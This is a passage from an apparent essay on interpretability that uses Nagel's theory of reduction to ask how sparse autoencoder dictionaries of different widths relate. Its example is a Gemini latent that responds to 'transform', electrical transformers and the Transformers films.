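These equations would serve as bridge laws from the atoms to each dictionary. They yield a bridge law from $B$ to $A$ only if $\mathbf{b}$ determines $\mathbf{a}$, meaning that any two inputs with the same code in $B$ also have the same code in $A$. In general there is no reason to expect that.

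One latent of the Gemini dictionary of width 4,096 responds to the word "transform", to electrical transformers, and to the *Transformers* films. Peng and colleagues write its direction as a mixture of directions from the dictionary of width 131,072, which has separate latents for these things. Another narrow dictionary, trained on different text, might group electrical transformers with power stations and the films with other science fiction. Both groupings follow from the wide dictionary's latents, but if we know only that the "transform" latent is active, we can't tell which of the other narrow dictionary's latents should be. We might be able to tell from the rest of the code. If we can't, the two narrow dictionaries are related like the thermal and electrical conductivity of a metal, which a theory of electrons explains without reducing either to the other.

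The example also shows that a formula for the direction isn't enough for a reduction to the common base. The mixture includes a latent for change in general, yet many texts that activate this latent in the wide dictionary don't activate the "transform" latent. Someone who derived the firing pattern from the mixture of directions would predict activity that doesn't occur. The function $g_A$ has to come from the encoder, or from a theory of how a narrow dictionary uses its limited number of latents. Peng and colleagues sketch such a theory. A family of two related features gets one general latent if there is room for only one, a latent for each feature if there is room for two, and all three latents if there is room for three. If a researcher could use this theory to predict a narrow dictionary's latents before training it, the atoms would explain the dictionary, and the base would have the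 independent support that Nagel required.

The "atoms" in these examples are currently the latents of the widest available dictionary. They are a reasonable stand-in, but they make the common base a third dictionary, with its own seed, training text and sparsity limit. Researchers could retrain this dictionary with a new seed and check which derivations still hold. Where the individual latents change but still span the same subspace, the subspace is the common base. It supports claims about removing everything in that subspace, but provides no translation for claims about a single latent within it.
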